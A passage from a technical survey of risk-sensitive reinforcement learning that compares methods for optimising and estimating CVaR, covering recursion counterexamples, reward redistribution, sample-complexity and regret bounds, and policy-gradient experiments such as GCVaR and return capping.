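| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest value | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The agent chooses a policy before the adversary picks the worst ζ for it, so the correct value is the larger of the two column minimums, max(−14, 0) = 0. The recursion instead takes the lowest of the row maximums, which is 4. This is the score of an agent that sees the adversary's choice before acting. Such an agent would pass when ζ is below 0.6 and gamble when it is above, but no real policy can do that because ζ is not an event in the world.

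Taking the minimum last never gives a lower number than taking the maximum last. The two agree only if the problem has a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. Chow and colleagues assumed a saddle point in their proof. Letting the players randomise creates one in many games but not here, because CVaR is convex in the distribution of returns, so a random mixture of policies scores no better than the weighted average of their scores. A finer grid doesn't help either, because the gap of 4 remains even if the computation treats the risk level exactly.

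Pflug and Pichler's decomposition still holds. For a fixed policy, the table has only one column of values, and its lowest entry is the correct CVaR, which is −14 for gambling and 0 for passing. Hau and colleagues suspect that the mistake went unnoticed because the recursion passes any test that only evaluates fixed policies.

A similar decomposition that other researchers had proposed for EVaR is wrong even for evaluating a fixed policy. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and there is no decision to make. At α = 0.75, the proposed formula gives 1/3, but the true EVaR is about 0.14. Hau and colleagues derived a correct formula for evaluating a policy under EVaR, but using it to choose a policy runs into the same problem as with CVaR.

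VaR escapes. A policy has a VaR of at least z if its chance of returning less than z is no more than α. The agent can divide that permitted chance among the next states as it likes, giving state s a share y(s), as long as the shares average to at most α:

VaR(X; α) = max over y of min over s of VaR(X given s; y(s))

Here the agent picks both the shares and the actions to raise the score, so the order of the two choices doesn't matter. The same is true of Bäuerle and Ott's method, where the designer maximises over both η and the policy. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) also uses a remaining target, but for VaR. It fixes a target return and finds the policy most likely to exceed it.

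The refuted idea still appears in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024), which builds a recursion on the risk level for a variant of CVaR that also allows for model errors, and states a theorem that the recursion's solution is the optimal value. Anyone relying on such a result should check how the proof justifies exchanging the maximum and the minimum.

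### Why the risk level misleads

In the first counterexample the agent might still pass, and so follow the right policy despite the wrong value. Hau and colleagues built a second example in which the recursion picks a bad policy. The two starting states are again equally likely, but state 2 now gives a reward of 200. In state 1 the agent can take a large gamble that gives 600 with probability 0.75 and −600 otherwise, take a small gamble that gives 400 or −100 with equal probability, or pass and get 0.

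| Choice in state 1 | CVaR at α = 0.25 | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | −200 | 0 | 133 |
| Small gamble | −100 | 50 | 100 |
| Pass | 0 | 0 | 67 |

At α = 0.5 the small gamble is best, with a CVaR of 50, but the recursion does not select it at any risk level. It selects either the large gamble or passing, and computes a CVaR of 100 for a policy whose true CVaR is 0. Hau and colleagues show that raising the stakes of the large gamble can make the loss from following the recursion arbitrarily large.

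Godbout and Durand traced this failure to how the policy reacts to the risk level. In the example, the recursion's policy passes in state 1 if the risk level is 0.5 or lower and takes the large gamble if it is higher. Starting from α = 0.5, the calculation leaves the level at 0.5, so the agent passes. Half of the runs then return 0 and half return 200. An adversary could hurt this agent most by moving all the probability to state 1, which would give the true CVaR of 0. But that would raise the risk level in state 1 to 1, where the policy prescribes the large gamble. The calculation therefore leaves out the effect of this attack on an agent that still passes.

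A gap between the calculated value and the policy's true CVaR provably appears exactly when no assignment of risk levels to the possible histories can simultaneously reproduce the adversary's worst attack, respect its budget at every step, and lead the policy to the actions it actually takes. A policy that ignores the risk level always meets the last condition, so it has no gap. The calculated value is also provably never below the true CVaR. Every error therefore makes the policy look safer than it is, which is worse for a safety criterion than making it look less safe. A designer can check for a gap by simulating the finished policy and comparing its tail average with the calculated value.

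Their other result concerns the claim that one policy can be optimal for every α. As the table shows, the best choice in state 1 is to pass at α = 0.25, take the small gamble at 0.5 and take the large one at 0.75. Godbout and Durand calculate that the agent arrives in state 1 with a risk level of 0.5 in all three cases. A policy that depends only on the state and the risk level would have to take three different actions in the same situation, so no algorithm can find one that is optimal for all three values of α.

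The result does not rule out a policy made for one value of α. In the same example, one policy takes the small gamble at risk levels of 0.5 and above and passes at lower levels. This policy is optimal at α = 0.5, and its calculated value of 50 is correct. Godbout and Durand leave open whether every history-dependent policy has a version like this without a gap. They still find the risk level appealing in practice because its range is fixed, and they recommend training a separate policy for each α.

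### Paying the agent as it goes

In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) returned to the remaining target and removed two practical obstacles. The first is that Bäuerle and Ott's agent gets no feedback until it learns its shortfall at the end of the episode, so a learning program has to work out which of perhaps hundreds of actions caused the shortfall.

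The second obstacle arises in endless episodes, which have no final step at which to count the shortfall. Programs usually solve such problems by guessing the value of each state and then applying the recursion repeatedly. This always works if the recursion is a contraction, meaning that each application brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor. Bäuerle and Ott's recursion is a contraction only on a narrow class of functions, which grow without limit as the target rises. Among bounded functions, its only solution is zero everywhere, so a program that starts with zeros, as many do, stays at zero.

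Muni and colleagues instead pay the agent at every step for the change in its shortfall. With remaining target m and reward r, the new reward is

(m)⁺ − (m − r)⁺

If a run of the coin-flip example with η = 0 loses 60 and then wins 30, the original scheme gives the agent a single reward of −30 at the end. The new scheme gives it −60 at the first flip, when its shortfall rises from 0 to 60, and +30 at the second, when the shortfall falls to 30. The total is −30 either way. In general, the intermediate shortfalls cancel, so the new rewards sum to the initial shortfall minus the final one. The initial shortfall depends only on η, so it doesn't affect the ranking of policies for a given η, and the designer accounts for it when comparing thresholds.

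With this change, the values are bounded by R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward or penalty in one step, and the recursion shrinks the distance between any two bounded guesses by the factor γ. Targets above R/(1 − γ) or below −R/(1 − γ) can be cut back to the nearer limit without affecting the result, because no sequence of later rewards could make up the difference. The unlimited range of the remaining target, an old objection, is therefore not a problem.

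The program still has to round the target to a grid. If the rewards are never positive, which the designer can arrange by subtracting a constant, rounding in one direction gives a value that is never above the best achievable CVaR, and rounding in the other gives one that is never below it. With grid spacing Δ, each is within

γΔ / (α(1 − γ))

of the best CVaR. The policy from the lower calculation is also guaranteed to do at least as well as its calculated value. The risk-level recursion offers the opposite, a value that the policy may fall short of.

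Muni and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated map, where a robot has to reach a goal without driving through craters. The penalty is 1 for each step and 10 for a crater, and the robot sometimes moves in an unintended direction. They used a grid of 5,000 targets and values of α from 0.01 to 1, and ran each resulting policy 10,000 times. One version of their algorithm was given the map's probabilities, and the other, a form of Q-learning, learned from experience.

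As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and the worst returns became less common. At small α, both versions had a better CVaR than the policy with the highest mean. The two versions differed noticeably only for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes from a corridor along the bottom of the map to a longer, safer path. The learning version had converged after 50,000 training iterations. In a separate test, the upper and lower calculations approached the best value as the grid became finer, as the theorem predicts.

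### One computation for every α

Muni and colleagues say that a single run of their algorithm covers all risk levels. Godbout and Durand's theorem might seem to rule this out, but it applies to policies that track a risk level, and here the agent tracks a remaining target. In the example with two gambles, the calculation for three starting targets looks like this:

| Starting target η | Best choice in state 1 | Expected shortfall | Score at α = 0.25 | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.75 |
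|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | Small gamble | 75 | −100 | 50 | 100 |
| 600 | Large gamble | 350 | −800 | −100 | 133 |

The best target is 0 at α = 0.25, 200 at α = 0.5 and 600 at α = 0.75. The three agents reach state 1 with different remaining targets, so one policy based on the remaining target can assign each the right action. Tracking the risk level instead would not distinguish them, because all three would be at 0.5.

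The choice of action and the expected shortfall in this table do not depend on α, which enters only in the last three columns, when the designer divides the shortfall by α and compares the scores. The part that takes the most computation can therefore be reused for every α, and only the search over η has to be repeated. Bäuerle and Ott's original method has the same advantage, which made the risk level attractive, whenever the program solves the problem for all targets, because the resulting table contains an optimal policy for every α. Godbout and Durand describe that method as limited to a single starting α, but this is true only of each policy it produces from a given starting target.

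### What the computation costs

The remaining-target method multiplies the size of the table needed to maximise the mean by the number of targets, so with 5,000 targets, a problem with 100 states becomes one with 500,000. Each update is simple arithmetic, though, while each update in the risk-level recursion requires solving a small optimisation problem for the adversary. A 2015 method by William Haskell and Rahul Jain avoids the recursion but requires solving a series of linear programs that approximate a harder, non-convex problem.

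If an episode has a fixed number of steps, no discounting and whole-number rewards, the program may not need to round. With penalties of 0 to 10 over 100 steps, the running total can take at most 1,001 values. Rewards with arbitrary decimals are harder, because the number of possible totals can double at each step.

For discounted problems, the error bound shows how the cost grows. To guarantee a CVaR within ε of the best, the grid needs about

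2γR / (α(1 − γ)²ε)

targets. Take penalties of up to 10 and a discount factor of 0.95, which make the largest possible loss 200. With 5,000 targets, the guaranteed error is about 15 at α = 0.1 and about 152 at α = 0.01, which is close to no guarantee at all. Bringing it down to 1 takes about 76,000 targets at α = 0.1 and 760,000 at α = 0.01. These are worst-case figures and real errors may be much smaller, but the guarantee is weakest for the most cautious designers.

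When the agent observes one move and its reward, the program can calculate what the next remaining target would have been for each target on the grid. Muni and colleagues therefore use each observation to update the values for all targets at once, so a finer grid needs more computation but no more interaction with the world. They prove that the learned values converge to the solution for the chosen grid, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the size of the updates shrinks at a suitable rate.

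It is less clear how well these results carry over to large problems. A robot with a camera has far too many states for a table, so a program would have to estimate the values with a neural network. Muni and colleagues' recursion still applies and would not need a grid, but they tested it only with tables, and their error bounds do not cover a network's estimation errors. Many methods avoid the recursion by adjusting a network's policy directly, but Muni and colleagues point out that most of these methods search only among policies that depend only on the current state. In the coin-flip example, such a search would stop at −40.

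## How much data a tail estimate needs

Most of the planning methods above start from known probabilities. A designer usually has only a record of real or simulated episodes, and has to estimate CVaR from it. The standard estimator puts the n recorded returns x₁, …, xₙ into Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula:

CVaR estimate = max over η of { η − (1/(αn)) Σ (η − xᵢ)⁺ }

If αn is a whole number, the CVaR estimate is the average of the αn lowest returns. At α = 0.05, 400 episodes put 20 returns in the tail. The other 380 affect the estimate only by determining where the tail begins.

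In large samples, the standard error of the estimate is about

√( (s² + (1 − α)m²) / (αn) )

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation, within the tail, of the shortfall below VaR. The denominator is the number of tail episodes, so the error grows as α shrinks unless the tail becomes much narrower as well. Suppose returns are normally distributed and the designer wants a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations. The mean needs 400 episodes. CVaR needs about 1,500 at α = 0.1, 2,400 at α = 0.05 and 8,400 at α = 0.01.

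CVaR is harder to estimate when returns are skewed. Policy A crashes to −50 in 5 per cent of runs and otherwise returns 10. After 400 runs, the standard error is about 0.65 for the mean and 6.5 for CVaR at α = 0.1.

The estimate is also too optimistic on average, because η is chosen to maximise it on the particular sample. With ten runs of A and α = 0.1, the estimate is the lowest return. About 60 per cent of such samples contain no crash and give an estimate of 10. The average estimate is −14, while the true CVaR is −20. Choosing among many policies by their estimated CVaR increases this bias, because the chosen policy is often one whose crashes happened not to occur in the sample.

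### Rare catastrophes and heavy tails

Suppose a system can lose 1,000,000 with probability 1 in 10,000. At α = 0.05 this lowers the true CVaR by about 2,000, because the catastrophe makes up 0.2 per cent of the tail. There is about a 96 per cent chance that it will not occur in 400 episodes. If it occurs once, it is one of the 20 tail episodes and lowers the estimate by 50,000. The estimate is therefore about 2,000 too high if the catastrophe is missing from the sample, and about 48,000 too low if it appears once.

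Guarantees for the estimator have to allow for such cases. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives one for losses scaled to between 0 and 1, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√(αn). If the true CVaR of the loss is 0.5 and α = 0.05, then with 400 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, the bound limits the underestimate only to 0.74, which guarantees nothing because an estimate that can't be negative can't be more than 0.5 too low. Reducing the limit to 0.1 takes nearly 16,000 episodes.

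The error can shrink more slowly when losses are unbounded. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) derives an error bound for heavy-tailed losses that is proportional to 1/α and to a power of 1/n. The power is the usual one half if the variance is finite. If only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, the power is one third, and halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) analyses an estimator for heavy tails that leaves out losses above a cut-off. This makes the estimate steadier, but it is a concern for safety because the largest losses are left out.

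### Learning a policy for static CVaR

A learning agent has to estimate the tails of many policies while still choosing among them. Researchers often measure its performance by regret, which is the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy the agent used, summed over K episodes.

*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proved the first regret bound for static CVaR. The result applies to every distortion measure whose distortion function has a bounded slope, and the regret bound is proportional to the maximum slope, which is 1/α for CVaR. It does not apply to VaR, whose distortion function jumps, or to the Wang transform, whose distortion function has an unbounded slope near zero.

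Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, asked how much of this dependence on α any algorithm could avoid. Their argument uses two slot machines that pay 0 or 1. At α = 0.05, suppose one machine pays nothing in 5 per cent of plays and the other in 4 per cent. The first has a CVaR of 0 and the second a CVaR of 0.2, because wins make up a fifth of its worst 5 per cent of plays. An agent that maximises CVaR must therefore detect a difference of one percentage point in how often the machines pay nothing. That difference reaches twice its standard error after about 3,400 plays of each machine. With α = 1, machines whose CVaRs differ by 0.2 might pay nothing in 50 and 30 per cent of plays, and 46 plays of each would be enough.

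Wang and colleagues turned this argument into a lower bound. With S states and M actions, and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, every algorithm has a regret of at least about √(SMK/α) on some problem. Their own algorithm tracks the remaining target, as Bäuerle and Ott's method does, but it reached this rate only under a further assumption about the returns. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removed the assumption without changing the algorithm. With H for the number of steps, and leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the bounds are:

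| Result | Regret grows as | What it assumes, besides finitely many states and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | (1/α)√(S³MHK) | A planner that can solve any known MDP for CVaR |
| Wang and colleagues, general case | (1/α)√(SMK) | Known reward distributions |
| Wang and colleagues, special case | √(SMK/α) | Known reward distributions, and returns spread continuously with no gaps |
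| Chen | √(SMK/α) | Known reward distributions |

The difference matters when α is small. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the episodes needed for a given average gap by a hundred under the general bound of Wang and colleagues, but only by ten under Chen's. The assumption Chen removed was also restrictive, because it rules out the jumps in the return distribution that are normal in planning problems.

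In Chen's proof, the algorithm chooses a target η between 0 and 1 by maximising η minus the estimated shortfall divided by α. A target of 0 scores 0, since returns are never negative, so the chosen target scores at least 0. Its estimated shortfall is therefore at most α. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance cannot exceed its mean, so the true variance is at most α plus an allowance for estimation error. Wang and colleagues had used a limit of 1 for this variance in the general case.

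The lower-order terms are still proportional to 1/α, and they may dominate for a very large number of episodes. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05, Chen's condition for the main term to dominate requires about 6.4 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

These algorithms are also optimistic by design. They value rarely tried actions more highly than the data support, so that the agent tries them. Wang and colleagues say that low CVaR regret guarantees safe exploration. However, an optimistic agent learns that an action is disastrous by taking it, which is hard to defend on a public road, though acceptable in a simulator.

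A simulator lets the designer sample the next state directly from any state and action. For static risk measures, *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* bounds the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best score. For CVaR, the general bound is proportional to 1/(α²ε²). The square on α may come from the generality of the proof, since Chen's main term implies that the number of samples grows only as 1/α.

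### Nested CVaR and states the agent rarely reaches

Nested CVaR can need far more data, because its value may depend on states that the agent almost never visits. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learns by playing whole episodes from a fixed start. Their bound on the number of episodes includes the smaller of two factors, 1/α^(H−1) and 1/w, where H is the number of steps per episode and w is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches any state at a given step. With ten steps, the first factor is 512 at α = 0.5 and a billion at α = 0.1.

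Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid these factors in general. In one of their examples, the agent has a real choice only in the last state of a chain. If the chain has six states and each leads to the next with probability 0.1, the agent reaches the last one about once in 100,000 episodes. For α below 0.1, the nested score still depends mainly on what the agent does there, while the choice would have almost no effect on static CVaR.

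A simulator removes this difficulty by starting the agent in the rare state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) assumes such a simulator, known rewards and a discount factor γ. Its upper bound on the sample size grows as 1/α² and as the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), with no exponential factor. Its lower bound grows as 1/α.

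*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* states a lower bound of 1/α² for the same problem, which would close the gap. But 1/α is enough for small errors in the one-step case, and discounting can multiply a one-step error by at most about 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is hard to reconcile with that case. The exact dependence on α therefore seems unsettled.

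### When a few records are wrong

The bounds so far assume that the data come from the system the designer wants to measure. Shapiro and Li's result about contamination concerns what happens if a small fraction ε does not. Suppose that fraction is replaced by a sure loss of κ. For losses, CVaR is the minimum of a family of averages, and each average changes in proportion to the mixture. Shapiro and Li use this to show that

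new CVaR of the loss ≥ (1 − ε) × old CVaR + εκ

However small ε is, the right-hand side grows without limit as κ grows. If ε is one in a million and κ is a billion, the inequality guarantees that CVaR increases by about 1,000, and at α = 0.05 the actual increase is about 20,000. VaR usually moves very little when ε is below α. It can still jump across a gap in the distribution, as A's does at α = 0.05, but making κ larger doesn't move it any further.

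False outcomes can also distort the mean. A false gain can raise the mean without limit but barely changes CVaR, which averages only the worst outcomes. A false loss that falls in the tail, however, moves CVaR up to 1/α times as far as it moves the mean.

A statistician may reasonably call this sensitivity to extreme values a defect. One faulty sensor reading of −1,000,000 among 400 episodes lowers the estimated CVaR at α = 0.05 by 50,000, which could lead a designer to reject a safe policy. Shapiro and Li note that others consider the sensitivity an advantage because it accounts for possible large losses. VaR is robust to such a reading because it doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond its threshold, which is also why it ignores how bad A's crash is.

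The correct reading depends on whether the extreme record is an error or a real event, which can't be determined from the returns alone. For a safety criterion, missing a real catastrophe is usually worse than treating an error as real, so it seems better to investigate extreme records one by one than to use a measure that ignores them.

Deliberate tampering is a harder case. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an agent that learns its reward from one human comparison per episode, when an adversary may reverse up to C of the answers. It assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the designer knows an upper limit on C. When the transitions are known, its regret bound over K episodes is √(K/α) + C/α, apart from factors shared by both terms. Over 10,000 episodes, about 22 reversed answers add as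 much to this bound as all the ordinary noise at α = 0.05, compared with 100 at α = 1.

### Scoring a forecast of CVaR

Some forecasts cannot be checked by repeating the same situation many times. A bank forecasts tomorrow's tail loss once, and a robot may pass through a particular state only once. The usual solution is a scoring rule, which compares each forecast with the outcome that followed. A statistic is elicitable if there is a scoring rule under which only its true value gets the best average score. The mean is elicitable with squared error, and VaR also has a suitable rule.

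No scoring rule for CVaR alone always makes the true CVaR the best forecast, as Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011. At α = 0.1, policy A and a guaranteed outcome of −20 both have a CVaR of −20. If such a rule existed, −20 would be the best forecast for each of them, and therefore also for a coin flip between them, because a forecast's average score for the coin flip is the mean of its average scores for the two. But the coin flip's CVaR is −27.5, because the worst tenth of its outcomes consists of 2.5 per cent at −50 and 7.5 per cent at −20.

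Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved in 2016 that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair. One score of the kind they describe, for a forecast v of VaR, a forecast c of CVaR and an outcome x, is

eᶜ · ( c − 1 − v + (v − x)⁺/α )

where lower is better. For any c, the best v is the one that maximises v − E[(v − x)⁺]/α. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, that v is VaR and the maximum is CVaR. The average score is then eᶜ(c − 1 − CVaR), which is lowest when c equals CVaR. If A's rewards are divided by ten, the correct forecasts at α = 0.1 are v = 1 and c = −2, with an average score of −0.14. Changing c to −1 gives 0, and changing it to −3 gives −0.10.

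An auditor who wants to compare two CVaR forecasters in this way should therefore also ask both for their VaR forecasts. The same score can train a neural network that outputs both VaR and CVaR. Using the score does not reduce the amount of data needed, because only outcomes below v provide information about the depth of the tail.

### Events that never appear in the data

If a record contains no catastrophe, the CVaR estimate gives catastrophes no weight at any α. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 makes the 1,000,000 loss contribute five times as much to the true CVaR, but a sample of 400 episodes still has a 96 per cent chance of containing no such loss, and the estimate now averages only the four worst episodes.

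A confidence bound can allow for unseen losses if someone supplies the largest possible loss, b. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) gives an upper bound on the CVaR of the loss that puts weight ε/α on b and the rest on the sample's tail. The margin for sampling error, ε, shrinks as 1/√n. At 95 per cent confidence, ε is about 0.061 for 400 episodes, which is larger than α = 0.05, so the data cannot lower the bound below b. With 10,000 episodes, b still gets a weight of about 24 per cent.

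A designer worried about one particular catastrophe can do better. After 400 episodes without it, its probability per episode is below about 0.75 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000,000, it could still lower CVaR at α = 0.05 by as much as 150,000. Reducing that figure to 2,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without the catastrophe.

In the limit of pure worst-case planning, no amount of data is enough. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* compares a system that always reaches a good state with one that rarely reaches a bad one. Their worst cases differ greatly, but for any fixed number of samples, the chance of a bad transition can be so small that the samples from the two systems will almost certainly look the same. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a minimum probability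 for every possible transition. If that minimum is 1 in 10,000, a problem with 10 states and 4 actions needs about 400,000 samples, ignoring logarithms. The designer has to get the minimum from a source other than the samples.

Extreme-value methods extend the observed tail with a fitted curve, and some policy-gradient methods sample bad episodes more often, but neither can reveal a kind of failure that is missing from both the data and the simulator. The designer has to add such a failure by hand and assign it a probability and a loss. Suppose one expert puts the chance of the 1,000,000 loss at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. Including the loss lowers CVaR at α = 0.05 by 2,000 under the first estimate and by 200 under the second. A run of 400 episodes without the loss is almost equally likely under both estimates.

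## Simulation experiments with CVaR as the objective

The learning algorithms behind the regret bounds store a value for every state, which is impractical even for Tetris. For problems of that size, researchers usually write the policy as a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, and tune the parameters in a simulator. A policy gradient method runs a batch of episodes, estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, and adjusts the parameters to raise the score.

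Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived this gradient for static CVaR. Their method, GCVaR, repeats four steps:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and sort them by return.
2. Take the return at the boundary of the worst α fraction as the estimate of VaR.
3. Discard every episode above that boundary.
4. Make the actions in each remaining episode less likely, in proportion to how far its return fell below VaR.

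In symbols, the estimate is

gradient ≈ (1/(αN)) Σ (xᵢ − VaR) · ∇ log Pᵢ

where the sum runs over the remaining episodes, xᵢ is the return of episode i, and Pᵢ is the probability that the policy gave to the actions in it.

Suppose an agent picks policy A with probability p and policy B otherwise. At α = 0.1, VaR is 5, which is B's return, unless p is close to 1. Runs of B lie exactly at VaR and good runs of A lie above it, so only the crashes affect the update. Each crash falls 55 below VaR. Since crashes happen only under A, the update lowers p, which raises the mixture's CVaR of 5 − 27.5p.

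Tamar and colleagues show that applying an ordinary policy gradient to the worst episodes, without subtracting VaR, can produce an arbitrarily large error. In the example, subtracting 100 from every return leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But at p = 0.5, three quarters of the worst tenth are then runs of B that returned −95. The simpler method counts those runs against B and pushes the agent towards A.

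Tamar and colleagues tested GCVaR on Tetris at α = 0.05, with batches of 1,000 games. They gave extra points for clearing several lines at once, which increased both the reward and the risk of waiting for a big score. The GCVaR agent had a lower mean score but a higher CVaR than an agent trained to maximize the mean. It also avoided building deep wells, gaps in the stack that can earn many points but raise the height of the board. At α = 0.01 with 200 games per batch, only two games fall in the tail. Sampling bad games more often in this setting made learning more than twice as fast.

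### Good episodes that teach the agent nothing

GCVaR can stop learning when many episodes end equally badly. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this failure "blindness to success" and demonstrates it in a small maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard takes a random amount that averages 32 points. Crossing therefore loses the agent 6.4 points on average, but about 76 in the worst 5 per cent of runs. As a result, the short path has the best mean, but a longer path around the guard has the best CVaR.

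Early in training, many episodes reached neither the guard nor the target and returned −32. With α = 0.05 and 400 episodes per batch, the agent learned from the worst 20, and in most batches all 20 returned −32. VaR was then also −32, so every shortfall was zero, which made the gradient zero. In some batches the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes, but none of those episodes were among the worst 20.

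More data hardly helps. If a fraction β of episodes, larger than α, share the lowest return, Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With a quarter of the episodes tied, this is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Tamar and colleagues had assumed continuous returns, which rules out ties, and suggested adding a little noise when rewards are discrete. The noise would satisfy their theorem's assumption, but it carries no information about which actions were better, so it would not get the agent out of the maze.

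Greenberg and colleagues' remedy has two parts. "Soft risk" starts training at α = 1, where every episode counts, and lowers α steadily until it reaches its target after 80 per cent of training. Meanwhile, a sampler learns which conditions lead to bad returns, such as a guard who is often present and charges a lot, and produces them more often. The method reweights the episodes to correct for this. The maze needed both parts:

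| Method | α during training | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCVaR | 0.05 | Ordinary | Fails to learn the long path |
| Sampler only | 0.05 | Harsher | Fails to learn the long path |
| Soft risk only | 1, falling to 0.05 | Ordinary | Learns the short path |
| Both | 1, falling to 0.05 | Harsher | Learns the long path |

Soft risk alone fails because the short path is better when α is near 1, and the agent doesn't abandon it later. The harsher conditions make the short path look bad from the start.

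In a second task, a car follows an erratic driver for 30 seconds as closely as it safely can. The driver brakes hard in about 4 per cent of episodes. At α = 0.01, the combined method's CVaR cost was 28 per cent lower than the baselines'. The combined method kept a longer distance and avoided the rare accidents that the agent trained for the mean had. GCVaR had a worse CVaR than that agent.

The third task was to choose how many servers to run when requests occasionally surge. The agent trained for the mean ran four by default, GCVaR ran eight at all times, and the combined method ran five and added more during a surge. Greenberg and colleagues report that the combined method beat GCVaR on the mean as well as on CVaR, so part of GCVaR's lower average performance came from a failure to learn rather than from caution.

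### Capping returns instead of discarding episodes

The sampler works only if the designer can control the training conditions. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) avoid this requirement in *Return Capping*. They keep every episode but count any return above a cap C as C. The agent then maximises the mean of the capped returns, E[min(X, C)], with a standard learning algorithm. They prove that if C equals the VaR of the CVaR-optimal policy, any policy that maximises this mean also has the best possible CVaR.

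The result is close to Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, because min(X, C) equals C minus the shortfall below C. Mead and colleagues also reward the agent at each step for the change in its capped total. Without discounting, this is the same reward that Muni and colleagues later used in their planning method.

The right cap is unknown in advance, so the program keeps moving the cap, C, towards the VaR of the current policy. If the cap fell to −32 in the guarded maze, every episode would count as −32 or less, and reaching the target would again earn nothing extra. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

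The cap can still settle at the wrong value. In the earlier problem with two coin flips, where the best CVaR at α = 0.75 is −36, suppose the agent always takes the second flip. Its VaR is −18, so the cap moves to −18. Under that cap, always taking the second flip has the same capped mean as taking it only after a loss, so the agent has no reason to switch, even though switching would raise its CVaR from −42 to −36.

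Mead and colleagues compared capping with three baselines: GCVaR, a standard policy gradient algorithm called PPO that maximises the mean, and their own adaptation of PPO to CVaR. One of their tasks was a betting game from Bäuerle and Ott. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each of which it wins with probability 0.8. The price of caution in this game is easy to work out for simple strategies:

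| Strategy | Mean final tokens | CVaR at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet everything each time | 268 | 0 |
| Bet a quarter each time | 37 | 17 |
| Never bet | 16 | 16 |

Betting everything has the highest mean but leaves the agent with nothing in 74 per cent of games. The other tasks were a car journey adapted from Rigter and colleagues and two harder versions of the guarded maze. Mead and colleagues report that capping consistently did better than the baselines given the same amount of simulated experience.

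### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning seems to suit CVaR better. An agent might, for example, learn 50 quantiles of the return that follows each action in each state. After each move, it shifts them towards the reward it received plus the discounted quantiles for the next state. Computing a CVaR from the learned distribution takes almost no extra work. Many programs choose the action with the best CVaR in every state, as in the fixed CVaR described earlier.

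Moghimi and Ku, in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, explain why this recipe is unreliable. They cite a 2022 paper by Shiau Hong Lim and Ilyas Malik, who found that the recipe may optimise neither static nor nested CVaR. Two of the earlier examples, both at α = 0.5, illustrate this.

In the first experiment, the agent can walk away with a certain return of −55 or play. The best static CVaR is −50, which requires playing and then gambling after tails. The fixed agent plays because it expects to gamble, but after tails it takes a certain −60 instead. A distributional agent learns from the returns of the actions it actually takes later, so it values playing at −60 and walks away.

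The second problem is the system that loses 100 only if ten coin flips all come up tails. Suppose the agent can pay 1 to avoid the flips. An agent that follows the recipe accepts them, because the final loss has a CVaR of only −0.2. An agent that optimizes nested CVaR would pay, because the flips have a nested CVaR of −100. The recipe therefore misses the static optimum in the first problem and the nested optimum in the second.

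Lim and Malik's correction brings back the remaining target from Bäuerle and Ott's method. In 2025, Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues developed *distributional dynamic programming*, which also adds a running total to the state and can optimise CVaR and other statistics of the return distribution.

Mead and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Luo and colleagues in which the correction did poorly against policy gradient methods. Greenberg and colleagues found that distributional methods have limitations similar to those of GCVaR, including blindness to success.

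### Predicting whether a run will end in the tail

*Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) also tracks the remaining target, y, but splits the value of an action into two quantities. The first, g, is the probability that the run will finish at or below the target. The second, f, is the expected remaining return, with runs that finish above the target counted as zero. The agent picks the action with the highest f − g·y, which is also the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the target.

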